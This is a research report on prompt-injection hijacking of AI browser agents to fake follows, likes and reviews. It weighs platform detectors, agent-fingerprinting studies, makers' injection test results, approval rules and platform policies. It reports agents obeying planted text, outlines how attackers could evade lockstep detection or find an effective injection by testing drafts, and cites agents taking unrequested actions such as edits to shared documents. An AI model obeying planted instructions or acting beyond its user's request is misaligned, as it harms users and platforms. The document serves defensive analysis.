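COMPA would have much less evidence for detecting a hijacked follow. On Twitter, it gave the application that sent a message more than twice the weight of any other feature. Egele's team considered this hard to fake, since an attacker who wanted messages to come from an iPhone app would need a real iPhone. But a hijacked agent acts in the owner's own browser, so the attacker doesn't need to fake the application. A follow also has no language or links to compare, and following an unfamiliar shop is weak evidence of hijacking because people often follow shops that are new to them.

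If the owner normally uses a phone and the agent uses a desktop browser, the change might be detectable, but it would be just as detectable when the agent followed someone at the owner's request.

A false review leaves more evidence, because the planted text gives every agent the same claim to post. The StakeBench agents that posted a false contamination warning repeated claims from a planted comment, and reviews like theirs might well share four consecutive words. However, a language model can easily word the claim differently each time.

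*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2017), by the same researchers, extended the approach to single high-profile accounts. Their earlier paper describes one such case from July 2011, when someone took over the Twitter account of Fox News's politics section and falsely reported that President Obama had been assassinated. The posts differed from the account's usual behavior on every feature except language. By contrast, a hijacked like may be no more unusual than the owner's other activity that day.

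### Looking for accounts that act together

An attacker who controls a limited number of accounts tends to reuse them. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used to detect the resulting lockstep behaviour. It searches for groups of at least n users who have all liked the same m Pages, which are profiles for businesses and other organisations. For each Page, the group's likes must fall within a window of length 2Δt. The windows for different Pages can be months apart, so an attacker can't avoid detection just by waiting between Pages.

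Beutel's team gives an example with n = 20, m = 5 and a one-week window, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose an attacker has N accounts and M Pages to promote, and uses as many accounts as possible on each Page in turn. Without forming a suspicious group, the attacker can immediately add

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

likes. With 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages, that is 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824 likes, compared with 100,000 if there were no limit. After that, the attacker can add fewer than 20 likes per Page each week.

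However, 4,000 of the 5,824 likes go to just four Pages, because the rule lets any number of accounts have up to four Pages in common. An attacker using hijacked agents would benefit from this limit without having to plan for it. If a planted comment made 10,000 agents like one Page in the same minute, CopyCatch would look for 20 accounts with five Pages in common and probably find none.

CopyCatch caught real people's accounts when an attacker used them repeatedly. Facebook staff investigated 22 of the groups it found in February 2013 and concluded that all 22 had obtained likes deceptively. Five groups consisted of fake accounts, thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and four came from malware, stolen passwords or tricking users. A malicious extension is one of the closest precedents for a hijacked agent, since it also runs in the owner's browser. But an extension stays installed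 and can like one Page after another, while an agent that reads a planted comment usually acts once. A detector like CopyCatch would more easily catch an agent that kept the instruction in its memory or loaded it from a skill like AIR's.

Beutel's team says false positives are very rare with its method. *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard, 2023) cites a later study that concluded the method produces many. Facebook keeps the method's settings secret, so it's hard to tell who is right.

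SynchroTrap, a more general system, is the subject of *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* by Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014). It records each action as a user, a time and a target, such as the Instagram account that the user followed. Two users' actions match if they have the same target and happen within a set time of each other, for instance an hour. The Jaccard similarity of users i and j is

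Sim(i, j) = |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ|,

where Aᵢ is the set of user i's actions over a period such as a week. The top of the fraction counts the actions that match, and the bottom counts all the different actions that either user took. SynchroTrap links every pair of users above a threshold and treats large linked groups as campaigns.

In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. These are the results for the two actions most like those an agent might take:

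| | Facebook Page likes | Instagram follows |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 201 | 531 |
| Accounts | 730,000 | 589,000 |
| Actions | 357 million | 65 million |
| Average actions per account | 489 | 110 |
| Share of sampled accounts that staff confirmed as malicious | 99.0% | 99.7% |

The averages show why SynchroTrap worked so well, and why it would struggle with accounts that each act once for the attacker. Suppose two accounts each have 200 likes that the other lacks, plus one planted like in common. Their similarity is 1/(200 + 200 + 1), or about 0.0025. To reach 0.5, they would need 400 likes in common. Comparing a single week's likes could raise the score to 1/5, if each owner liked only two other things that week. But two strangers with equally few likes who happened to like the same popular video within an hour would get the same score, so a threshold low enough to catch the hijacked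 pair would also link huge numbers of ordinary users.

SynchroTrap can also match actions by IP address instead of target, which exposes accounts run from the same few machines. That doesn't help when each agent runs in its owner's home. Cao's team proves an upper limit on the number of accounts that can act on one target without detection, but the limit is too high to matter in practice. With 168 one-hour windows in a week, it is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts.

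*Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues) presents FRAUDAR, a method designed to detect fraudsters who disguise their activity or use hijacked accounts. In a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used follower-buying services. FRAUDAR searches for groups of accounts with unusually many follows per account. If 100 accounts all follow the same 100 customers, there are 10,000 follows among 200 accounts, or 50 per account. A shop with 1,000 hijacked followers has 1,000 follows among 1,001 accounts, or about one per account, which looks the same as any other shop with 1,000 followers.

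### Evidence at the target

Hijacked accounts may have in common only that they followed the same shop and that their agents had just read the same page. A platform that hosts both the page and the shop can check for this pattern. Suppose 100,000 accounts load a product page in a month, and normally one visitor in 10,000 follows a particular shop within a minute. The platform would expect ten follows, with random variation of about three (√10). If a planted comment adds 50 more, the excess is far too large to be chance. Five-sixths of the 60 followers are then hijacked, even though none of their accounts looks unusual.

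Two extra follows would be too few to distinguish from normal variation. But if the attacker plants comments on many pages, every comment has to benefit the same shop, so the platform can add up the follows each shop receives.

Such a surge shows that the follows had a common cause, but the cause may be innocent. A popular comment recommending the shop would also send it followers from one page. To tell the two apart, the platform would have to check the comments for text aimed at AI agents. It can't do this if the text was planted on another site, and it may not know which page the agents read.

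In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for bursts of activity on individual Moltbook posts. They counted an episode when at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes in 30 days of data covering 57,465 posts. The average episode involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes.

Posts with these bursts received 506 per cent more comments and upvotes in their first five days than similar posts without them. This is weak evidence that coordination draws in other agents, because the five-day totals appear to include the burst itself. A burst has at least five reactions by definition, while a comparison post may have none. When the researchers excluded accounts linked to Moltbook's own system, the difference fell to 365 per cent.

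A burst also doesn't show that anybody organised it. Moltbook's agents wake on timers and read the newest posts, so an interesting post could easily attract five of them within minutes. Mukherjee and colleagues identified suspicious cases by combining bursts with Moltbook's own spam labels, but they warn that the labels are incomplete and that nobody has independently checked them.

The same rule would probably miss a slow campaign on an ordinary platform. At 2,000 hijacked follows a month, about one every 22 minutes, five would seldom arrive together. A platform would do better to compare totals over days or weeks with what it normally expects for that shop and page.

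Central instructions can leave other traces. Keller and colleagues (2020), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, studied accounts that South Korea's intelligence service used in a disinformation campaign during the 2012 presidential election. The researchers knew which accounts took part from a list produced in court proceedings. Signs of coordination between the accounts distinguished them from ordinary users better than the individual traits that bot detectors usually rely on. Planted text is also a central instruction, and the agents that obey it will share a target and perhaps some wording. Their timing is less revealing because users determine when their agents read the text.

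AI could also make these traces harder to detect. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI agents that coordinate, infiltrate communities and create a false impression of consensus. If each agent has its own style and schedule, investigators can no longer identify the swarm by copied text or shared working hours. Hijacked accounts already vary in these ways because different people own them. But a campaign still has to benefit somebody, and investigators can see an unexplained gain for one shop or candidate however varied its supporters are.

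### Telling agents from people

A platform could narrow its search for hijacked actions if it knew which actions came from agents. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browser agents, including Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome, with 56 students. Both groups booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a website that recorded their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Each agent completed 1,000 runs, and the students together completed 546.

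The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the page. Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it, and the agents that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keys. A classifier that used only behaviour had an F1 score of 0.9994, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found.

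The classifier did much worse on a task it had not seen in training, with F1 scores between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding details of the browser and computer raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the gain may not carry over to real use. The agents ran on a few test machines or their makers' servers, while the students used their own computers, so the classifier could have succeeded partly by recognising the test machines. An agent running in its owner's browser would share most of those details with the owner.

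The classifier was also slow to reach its best performance, needing about three minutes of behaviour, or about one minute with the browser details. A hijacked agent can follow a shop in seconds, although the platform could still reassess the follow later in the visit.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also identified agents perfectly from their behaviour. They tested six agents, 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, but compared behaviour only between the agents and people. They trained and tested the classifier on visits to the same pages, so the result doesn't show how well it would work elsewhere. The two studies also found different agent behaviour. In Kang's test, Claude and ChatGPT moved the pointer between clicks and typed one character at a time. In the FP-Agent test, neither moved the pointer continuously, ChatGPT's agent pasted its text, and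 Claude normally filled in boxes without pressing keys. The researchers used different versions of these products, and a detector would need updating whenever a product changed.

Neither study tested agents that were trying to pass as people. This gap matters less for hijacking than for other abuse, because the attacker doesn't control how the agent moves the pointer. But developers may make their agents behave more like people for ordinary reasons, such as getting past bot blockers on websites.

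Existing tools seem to detect agents less reliably than these classifiers. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria turned on the free AI-bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The seventh, Manus, identifies itself, which is probably how Cloudflare recognised it.

### An agent did it, but did the user want it?

These classifiers can detect that an agent clicked a button, but not whether its user wanted the click. If one agent follows a shop because its user asked it to, and another does so because of a planted comment, both may move the pointer to the button in the same way. Some agents now sign their requests to prove which product sent them, but both follows could carry a valid signature.

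Blocking every follow by an agent would also stop the follows that users want. If 2,000 of every million agent follows were hijacked, a complete block would stop 499 wanted follows for each hijacked one.

A platform that knows which visitors are agents can learn more by comparing them with people who read the same page. In the product page example, suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 visitors are agents. Suppose also that people follow the shop 10 times, or about once per 9,900 visits, while agents follow it 50 times, or once per 20 visits. The gap is more likely to come from text that people can't see, or would ignore, than from a persuasive recommendation, which would have persuaded people too.

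The comparison isn't conclusive, because people may use agents for different tasks. Users who send an agent to a page full of shops may have asked it to follow the best ones. The agent's maker can check the original request, but the platform sees only the visit. Neither study of agent behaviour compared hijacked actions with wanted ones, so there is no measure of how accurately the two can be told apart.

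### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when hijacked accounts are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts are hijacked, and its detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 9,500 accounts correctly and 99,900 wrongly, so only about 9 per cent of its flags are right.

In general, if a share π of accounts is hijacked, the detector catches a share s of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of correct flags is

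sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

In this example, the false-positive rate f would have to be below about 0.1 per cent for at least half the flags to be right. COMPA's check of individual habits, without the search for similar messages, flagged 4 per cent of randomly chosen tweets. A detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 400,000 accounts.

The reported figures can be misleading. COMPA's 3.6 per cent is the share of its flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent accounts it flagged. SynchroTrap's 99 per cent is similarly the share of its flags that were right. Both systems achieved these figures by requiring evidence from groups of accounts, which accounts that each act only once may not provide.

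Narrowing the search before running the detector helps a great deal. The detector has the same error rates in every row of the table below. The second and third rows assume that 500,000 accounts used an agent, that 200,000 of those agents read the planted page, and that 5 per cent of the agents that read it followed its instructions.

| Accounts the platform checks | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
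|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 500,000 that used an agent | 9,500 | 4,900 | 66% |
| 200,000 whose agents read the planted page | 9,500 | 1,900 | 83% |

Assuming constant error rates favours the detector. A detector that relied on agent-like behaviour couldn't tell hijacked actions from genuine ones in the second and third rows, because every account there used an agent. The platform would need other evidence that the owner hadn't wanted the action.

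### Banning accounts or discounting actions

Banning everyone the detector flagged would punish 109,400 people, none of whom had done anything wrong. Better detection would reduce the number of bans, but the remaining bans would still be unfair.

Mistakes do much less harm when the platform discounts the suspicious action. Suppose a shop has 50 genuine followers and 100 hijacked ones. If the platform ignores 95 per cent of the hijacked follows and 1 per cent of the genuine ones, its ranking system counts about 55 followers instead of 150. An honest shop with 1,000 followers loses ten, but its rivals lose the same proportion, so their ranking hardly changes.

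| Response | If the action was hijacked | If the platform is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | The platform loses an innocent customer | The same |
| Stop the account liking things for a month | The owner loses a feature through no fault of their own | The same |
| Ask the owner whether they meant it | The owner can undo it | A brief annoyance |
| Leave the action out of rankings | The false signal disappears | One genuine follow doesn't count |
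| Penalise the shop that benefited | The attacker may lose more than they gained | An honest shop loses sales |

Facebook has used several of these responses. When CopyCatch caught an account, Facebook removed some of its likes from the past month, which lowered the Pages' like counts, and blocked it from liking Pages for the next month. When SynchroTrap found a campaign, Facebook undid the actions and made the accounts in large groups pass a test meant to tell people from software. Like a personhood credential, that test wouldn't show whether the person had wanted to follow the shop.

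Something similar may have happened on Twitter. Three months after the COMPA experiment, 76 per cent of the flagged messages had disappeared, compared with 18 per cent of a sample from groups that COMPA had classified as harmless. Only 0.6 per cent of the accounts behind the flagged messages showed up as suspended. Either Twitter or the owners had removed the messages and kept the accounts.

Penalising a shop for receiving hijacked follows is risky because a competitor could plant text that makes agents follow an honest shop, then wait for the platform to punish it. If the platform only ignores the hijacked follows, the competitor gains nothing.

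Platforms could get the missing evidence about what owners wanted by asking them. A platform that was suspicious of one shop could ask a sample of the shop's recent followers whether they had meant to follow it, and disregard the whole surge if most said no. The question would have to reach the owner and not the agent, as with Facebook's request to confirm a like. The answers would be imperfect because some people won't remember which shops they followed.

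Jahn and colleagues propose an automatic method for discounting votes. It groups accounts by how they have voted on many posts, discards the accounts that seem inauthentic and counts only the votes of the rest, which they call a jury. In a computer simulation, the jury's majority vote was a much more accurate measure of the quality of posts than the majority vote of all accounts. But the simulation divided accounts into authentic and inauthentic ones, whereas a hijacked account is authentic except for one or two votes. The method would probably keep such an account in the jury and count its false vote, so a platform would need to judge each vote separately.

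In April 2022, the same researchers bought 100 Twitter likes for $3.85, which put a clearly labelled test tweet at the top of the main feed for Danish politics for several hours, at least for people who were logged out or had new profiles. An attacker who spent $100 planting text to hijack agents would need about 2,600 likes from it to match that price. Better lockstep detection would narrow the price gap between the two methods by making bought likes more expensive, because it works best against accounts that sellers use repeatedly.

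A platform has to act before a false signal has had its effect. SynchroTrap took a few hours to process each day's activity and about 15 hours for a weekly analysis. That is fast enough for follower counts and most product ratings, which matter for months. But a new post can win or lose its place on a front page within five hours, so the platform would have to leave suspicious votes out of the ranking until it had checked them. Holding back every vote by an agent would be simple, but it would also delay the votes that users had asked their agents to cast.

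## Product documents: what agent makers guard against

An agent's maker can compare each action with the user's request, which the platform never sees. OpenAI's published rule for its current browser agent requires the user's approval for payments and bookings, but doesn't mention follows, likes, votes or reviews. So the main protection against an unrequested follow is the model's resistance to planted text, which improved greatly in OpenAI's 2026 tests.

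### Which actions need approval

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer for paying users. ChatGPT is supposed to ask before any action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Following an account is easy to reverse and doesn't commit the user to anything, so this rule probably doesn't cover it.

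OpenAI's older agents had similar rules. According to Futurism, Operator, an early web agent, asked before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, Operator's successor, since retired, asked before "high-impact actions". These rules all depend on how much an action matters to the user, so they work better against theft than against fake follows.

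The French company Mistral has a broader rule for its agent, Work, which acts through connected services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

| Action | OpenAI's cloud browser | Mistral's Work |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Asks before payments | Not mentioned, but probably counts as creating an order |
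| Private message | Not mentioned on the help page | Asks |
| Public post | Not mentioned | Asks |
| Review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but probably counts as posting |
| Follow | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; might count as creating or modifying |
| Like or vote | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; might count as creating or modifying |
| Account creation | Probably covered as an account commitment | Not mentioned, but probably counts as creating |

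Two companies don't represent the whole industry, and an agent may ask for confirmation in cases that its help page leaves out. OpenAI also gives its agents a longer confirmation policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model it released in September, that policy covers purchases and "certain communications". For some of its agents, OpenAI has a second model check certain actions, partly to catch the publishing of content the user didn't ask for. An unrequested review would therefore face more scrutiny than an unrequested follow.

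The earlier model assumed that confirmation steps stop half of the follows an attacker attempts. If agents never ask users before following an account, the attacker gets twice as many follows as in that model.

The confirmation policy is also weaker than a technical block because it consists of instructions to the model and relies on the model to request confirmation when needed. Planted text that can get an agent to follow a shop might also get it to act as if the user had already agreed.

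### The makers' own injection tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how well their models resist indirect prompt injection, but they use different attacks and count success differently.

| Agent or model | Attack | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacker (GPT-Red) | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Not stated | Not stated | 2.87% |
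| GPT-6 Astra | Proven attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same attacks | 15 per scenario | Not stated | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Automated attacker (Shade) | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| The same | The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| The same | The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The GPT-6 Sol figure comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If Sol and Astra were given the same test, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often on Sol as on Astra, so an agent's resistance to attack depends heavily on which model runs it. OpenAI has since replaced both models and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Claude figures are older still. They come from Anthropic's tests of a February 2026 model, as quoted by SuperAlign, a company with an interest in showing that AI makers' own protections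 fall short.

Gray Swan's attacks were meant to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. The published results don't show whether a model that resists them would also resist an attacker's instruction to follow an account. It might resist the follow less well because the instruction looks less dangerous, or just as well if it has learned to ignore any instruction that didn't come from its user.

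In September OpenAI also launched "dots", agents that run all the time and handle their owners' email, messages and web tasks. In 100 test runs, OpenAI sent simulated dots 50,000 emails, 16,600 of which contained attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another test, an automated attacker rewrote its email after each failure based on the agent's previous response. All 2,638 attempts failed.

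These results are impressive, but they don't rule out some small actions. If a test has n independent trials and no successes, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 16,600 emails, that is 0.018 per cent, or up to 18 actions from 100,000 exposed agents. But each run included 166 attacks on the same agent, so the trials weren't fully independent. Counting each run as one trial gives a much weaker limit of 3 per cent per run.

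Another test more closely resembled the situation on Moltbook. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed its instructions.

Dots overstepped in small ways even without being attacked. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks and looked for actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It found no severe violations but some moderate ones, such as unrequested edits to a shared document. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. OpenAI describes these as actions that a reasonable user might not strongly object to, and an unwanted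 follow would fit that description.

### Why the rates don't scale simply

Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, argues that stopping 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in application security because a determined attacker will find the remaining gap. That gap is serious when one successful attack can expose someone's email. An attacker collecting follows needs many successes, so a lower success rate hinders them more.

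Suppose planted text works on 0.21 per cent of the agents that read it, the agents never ask before following, and the platform leaves 80 per cent of the follows in place. If 1,000 agents read the text, the shop gains about two followers. With 100,000 agents, it gains about 170, which is enough to matter to a small business.

This calculation needs the success rate of one fixed text on agents that haven't seen it before. A rate after 200 attempts instead measures the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed at least once, so the 57.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't mean that 57.1 per cent of agents would obey a planted comment.

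The single-attempt rate can't be calculated from the many-attempt rate either. An 8.5 per cent chance of success over 15 attempts is consistent with an average rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent per attempt. The average would be near the bottom if each success came in a different scenario after many failed attempts, and at the top if attacks succeeded every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest. The Claude results also show that attempts aren't independent. If each had a separate 17.8 per cent chance, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was only 78.6 per cent.

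Even an accurate average can hide how well a single planted text works. Suppose two models each obey 0.2 per cent of planted texts on average. The first obeys any given text 0.2 per cent of the time, so 100,000 exposed agents produce about 200 follows. The second always obeys one text in 500 and never obeys the others. Most attackers would get nothing, but one who found the right text could get 100,000 follows. Attackers can look for that text by testing drafts on their own subscriptions before planting anything.

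Makers have an advantage because they can watch for the same attack across all their users. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief when Atlas launched, said the company had prioritised systems for identifying and blocking attack campaigns quickly. Willison liked this approach, though it doesn't protect the first people affected. It may also work less well against fake follows, since few users would notice and report them.

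### Training and monitoring

OpenAI trains its models against attacks written by another AI system, GPT-Red, which plants instructions in material that the model reads during a task. The training makes the model better at resisting those instructions while preserving its ability to finish the user's task. OpenAI had already used this approach on its Atlas browser. In December 2025, it gave Atlas a newly trained model after internal testing uncovered a new class of attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

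Training can't teach an agent to ignore page text altogether, because the agent needs that text to choose its next action. Piet and colleagues give this as a reason such training suits browser agents poorly. A shopping page may legitimately tell visitors to choose a size before continuing, and an agent that ignored this couldn't buy the item.

Makers therefore add a second model or a classifier, a program that sorts text or actions into categories such as safe and unsafe. Some websites now offer ChatGPT ready-made functions called site tools. Before using one, ChatGPT checks whether the action matches the user's request, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. This check could catch an unrequested follow, because it compares the action with the request instead of looking for serious harm. But most sites have no such tools. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer for dots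 also did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action.

### Logged-out modes and site permissions

An agent that isn't logged in to a platform can't follow anyone there. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies. Stuckey recommended this mode for any task that didn't require the user's accounts. It was a strong defence against false follows and votes, but a logged-out agent could still fill in a public signup form.

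OpenAI has since given its agent more access. In July 2026, OpenAI told users to use the cloud browser only on public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. The browser began to support logins in August, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. When the agent reaches a login page, the user enters the password in a secure form that the model can't see. The agent then stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires.

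The secure form protects the password, but a hijacked agent doesn't need the password to follow a shop.

The cloud browser still reduces exposure because it starts with no logins. Signing in to one marketplace there doesn't give the agent access to the user's social networks. By contrast, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a tool that works in the user's own Chrome browser and can use sites where they are already signed in.

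Both products normally ask before the agent uses a new website. This could stop an attack that starts on one site and ends on another, if the user notices the unfamiliar name. It does little when the planted comment and the shop are on the same marketplace, because permission to read the reviews also lets the agent press the follow button. Users can also allow a site permanently or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against the latter.

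Atlas also had a "watch mode", which was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. OpenAI's help page gives financial institutions as an example. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank soon after the launch, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application. Even if watch mode had worked, a shop or discussion forum might not have counted as sensitive.

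### Fixing the plan before reading the page

Piet and colleagues call their fixed-program design compile-and-execute. A language model writes the program from the user's request and a list of functions the website offers, and ordinary software then runs it.

In the coffee grinder example, the user wants a summary of the customer comments. The program would have three steps:

1. Fetch the comments.
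2. Give them to a language model that can only return a summary.
3. Show the summary to the user.

The planted comment arrives in step 1, after the program is complete. The comment may fool the model in step 2, but that model can't click anything and the program contains no instruction to follow an account, so the worst result is a misleading summary. Piet and colleagues point out that the same comment could lead an ordinary agent to add an item to the user's shopping cart, even though the user never asked to buy anything.

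The design gives much less protection when the user asks the agent to post. Suppose the user wants a review of the grinder that takes account of what other customers are saying, as in StakeBench. The program would be:

1. Fetch the recent reviews.
2. Have a language model write a new review and choose a star rating.
3. Post the review and rating.

Posting is now part of the program, so planted text only has to influence what step 2 produces. The software can check that the rating is a whole number from one to five, but not that it is fair, so a false contamination warning could still lead to a one-star review under the user's name. But the planted text couldn't make the agent review a second product or follow a shop.

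Requests that don't name a specific target have the same weakness. If a user asks the agent to follow the best coffee shop on a marketplace, the program contains one follow action, and a planted comment may influence which shop the agent follows. The attacker can gain followers this way only from users who wanted to follow a shop.

Piet's team examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop and a forum, to see how many suit this design. They judged that a program could be written in advance for all of them. For 81 per cent, the program needed no language model while it ran. The other 19 per cent needed one to interpret text, so they remain open to the kind of influence in the review example. The team didn't run an agent on these tasks, and it assumed that every website offered a complete set of functions.

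Real websites fall well short of that. The forum's own interface for software supports only 33 per cent of its 129 tasks. A developer could fill the gaps by writing functions that press the site's buttons, but those functions may break when the site changes. If an AI system writes them from live pages, text planted on those pages could also corrupt them. A function for fetching reviews might then contain hidden code that makes every agent using it follow the same shop.

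Fixed programs also handle unexpected input badly. If the user misspells "furniture", the program may search for the misspelling, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would try again. Some requests don't suit a fixed program at all, such as asking an agent to read new emails and do whatever they require. For these cases, Piet and colleagues suggest an ordinary agent with fewer powers, for example one that can read pages but must ask before each change.

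Two older designs use similar ideas. CaMeL uses one model to plan and a separate model, without access to tools, to read untrusted text. It also checks each action against rules about where the action's data came from. Fides labels data by how trustworthy and how private it is, and hides some results from the planning model. The tests of both designs used named functions, such as sending a message. A browser click is harder to control because its effect depends on the page. Clicking the same spot might open a product on one page and place an order on another.

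### The cost of asking

A maker could avoid much of this engineering by having the agent ask the user before every follow or vote, but nearly all the questions would be unnecessary. At the hijacking rate in the earlier example, 499 of every 500 questions would be about follows the user wanted. Someone whose agent follows ten accounts a month would see a hijacked request about once every four years, and might well approve it out of habit.

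Piet and colleagues warn that frequent human review leads to this kind of habituation, but they don't measure it. Better evidence would come from a study that mixed unwanted follows in with ordinary requests and counted how many people approved them.

Indirect signs suggest that people find the questions tiresome. Futurism complained that Operator's confirmations undercut the idea of an agent that works on its own. Makers also let users turn many of the questions off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that ask by default before making changes in connected apps, but a business can choose "Never ask" for some apps. Claude for Chrome has a mode called "Act without asking". *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to trigger some of Claude's built-in tasks. Manifold rated the flaw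 more severe for people who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read their data silently.

OpenAI's tests suggest that asking for confirmation helps much more with models prone to causing harm than with safer ones. OpenAI gave agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then counted the runs with harmful outcomes that the user hadn't authorised. The confirmation policy reduced these from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. None of the reported categories was specifically about follows or votes, so the policy might make more difference to those.

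A better rule for small actions might be to ask only about those the user didn't request. A person who asked for a summary would then see a question about following a shop, which would be unusual enough to attract attention. The question should describe the button itself and not rely on the agent's explanation, since a hijacked agent can make an unwanted action sound useful.

### Logs and undo

Follows and votes are also easy to reverse, so a record of them is more useful than a record of payments. After each task, an agent could list every change it made in the user's accounts, with the page it was reading at the time and a button to undo the change. The user could check the list when convenient and would not have to confirm legitimate follows with an extra click.

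Current records fall short of this. OpenAI doesn't keep a separate, complete record of what Codex does in Chrome. It stores browser activity only when it becomes part of the conversation, for instance as a screenshot or a record of a tool the agent used. Businesses using the now-retired ChatGPT agent could export users' conversations for compliance checks, but the export left out individual actions. An employer investigating a strange follow made from the company account might have had little evidence of how it happened.

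Few users would check such a list to protect a rival shop's ranking, so the records may be more useful to the maker. If 3,000 agents followed the same shop when their users had asked only for summaries, the maker would have strong evidence of hijacking, and the records would show which pages the agents had read. OpenAI already runs automated monitoring for behaviour the user didn't authorise whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools in its public products, so it may be able to add a check for unrequested follows.

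The maker could then undo the follows or tell the platform to ignore them. But keeping detailed records of what millions of people's agents do would create a privacy risk, and undoing a false vote the next day may be too late to matter.

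## Rules and law: who answers for an action the user did not choose

Platform rules often make account owners responsible for whatever their agents do, even actions the owners never asked for. Consumer law handles this better. In the United States, a federal rule on fake reviews and followers explicitly covers hijacked accounts and penalises the people who buy and sell false signals. But no court appears to have decided who is liable when planted text makes an agent follow, vote or post.

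### Definitions built on fake accounts

Platforms mostly define false engagement as engagement that involves a fake account, a deceptive network or a payment. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy bans deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals", where assets include accounts, Pages and groups. But hijacked accounts are authentic, and the attacker controls each one only long enough to make one click. An older version of the policy separately banned "Inauthentic Engagement", but that ban also applied only to networks of inauthentic assets.

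Meta's *Spam* policy bans engagement at very high frequencies, whether manual or automatic, and the buying or exchanging of likes and follows. Neither ban clearly covers a hijacked account that gives one like and gets nothing in return. The policy also bans links to pages that use clickjacking, the trick behind likejacking, but a comment planted to deceive an agent needs no link. Meta could still apply its general ban on content designed to deceive users and artificially increase viewership, if deceiving a user's agent counts as deceiving the user.

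X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans inauthentic use of likes, follows and similar features to affect traffic, which is broad enough to cover someone who plants text to misdirect an agent. X deals with compromised accounts separately, and the causes it gives as examples are leaked login details, weak passwords, malware and unsafe networks. A comment can misdirect an agent without any of these.

Google's rules come closer to covering this problem. YouTube's fake engagement policy covers numbers inflated by serving videos to "unsuspecting viewers", so views from real people can count as fake. Google Maps requires reviews to reflect a genuine experience. A review with an invented contamination warning breaks that rule regardless of what the account's owner knew, and Google can remove it without accusing the owner of anything. Reddit bans vote manipulation, but its rule is aimed mainly at people who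 use several accounts or automated voting.

Platforms also differ on whether an agent may act in a user's account. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) and X's *Automation rules* (2026) deal with this most directly.

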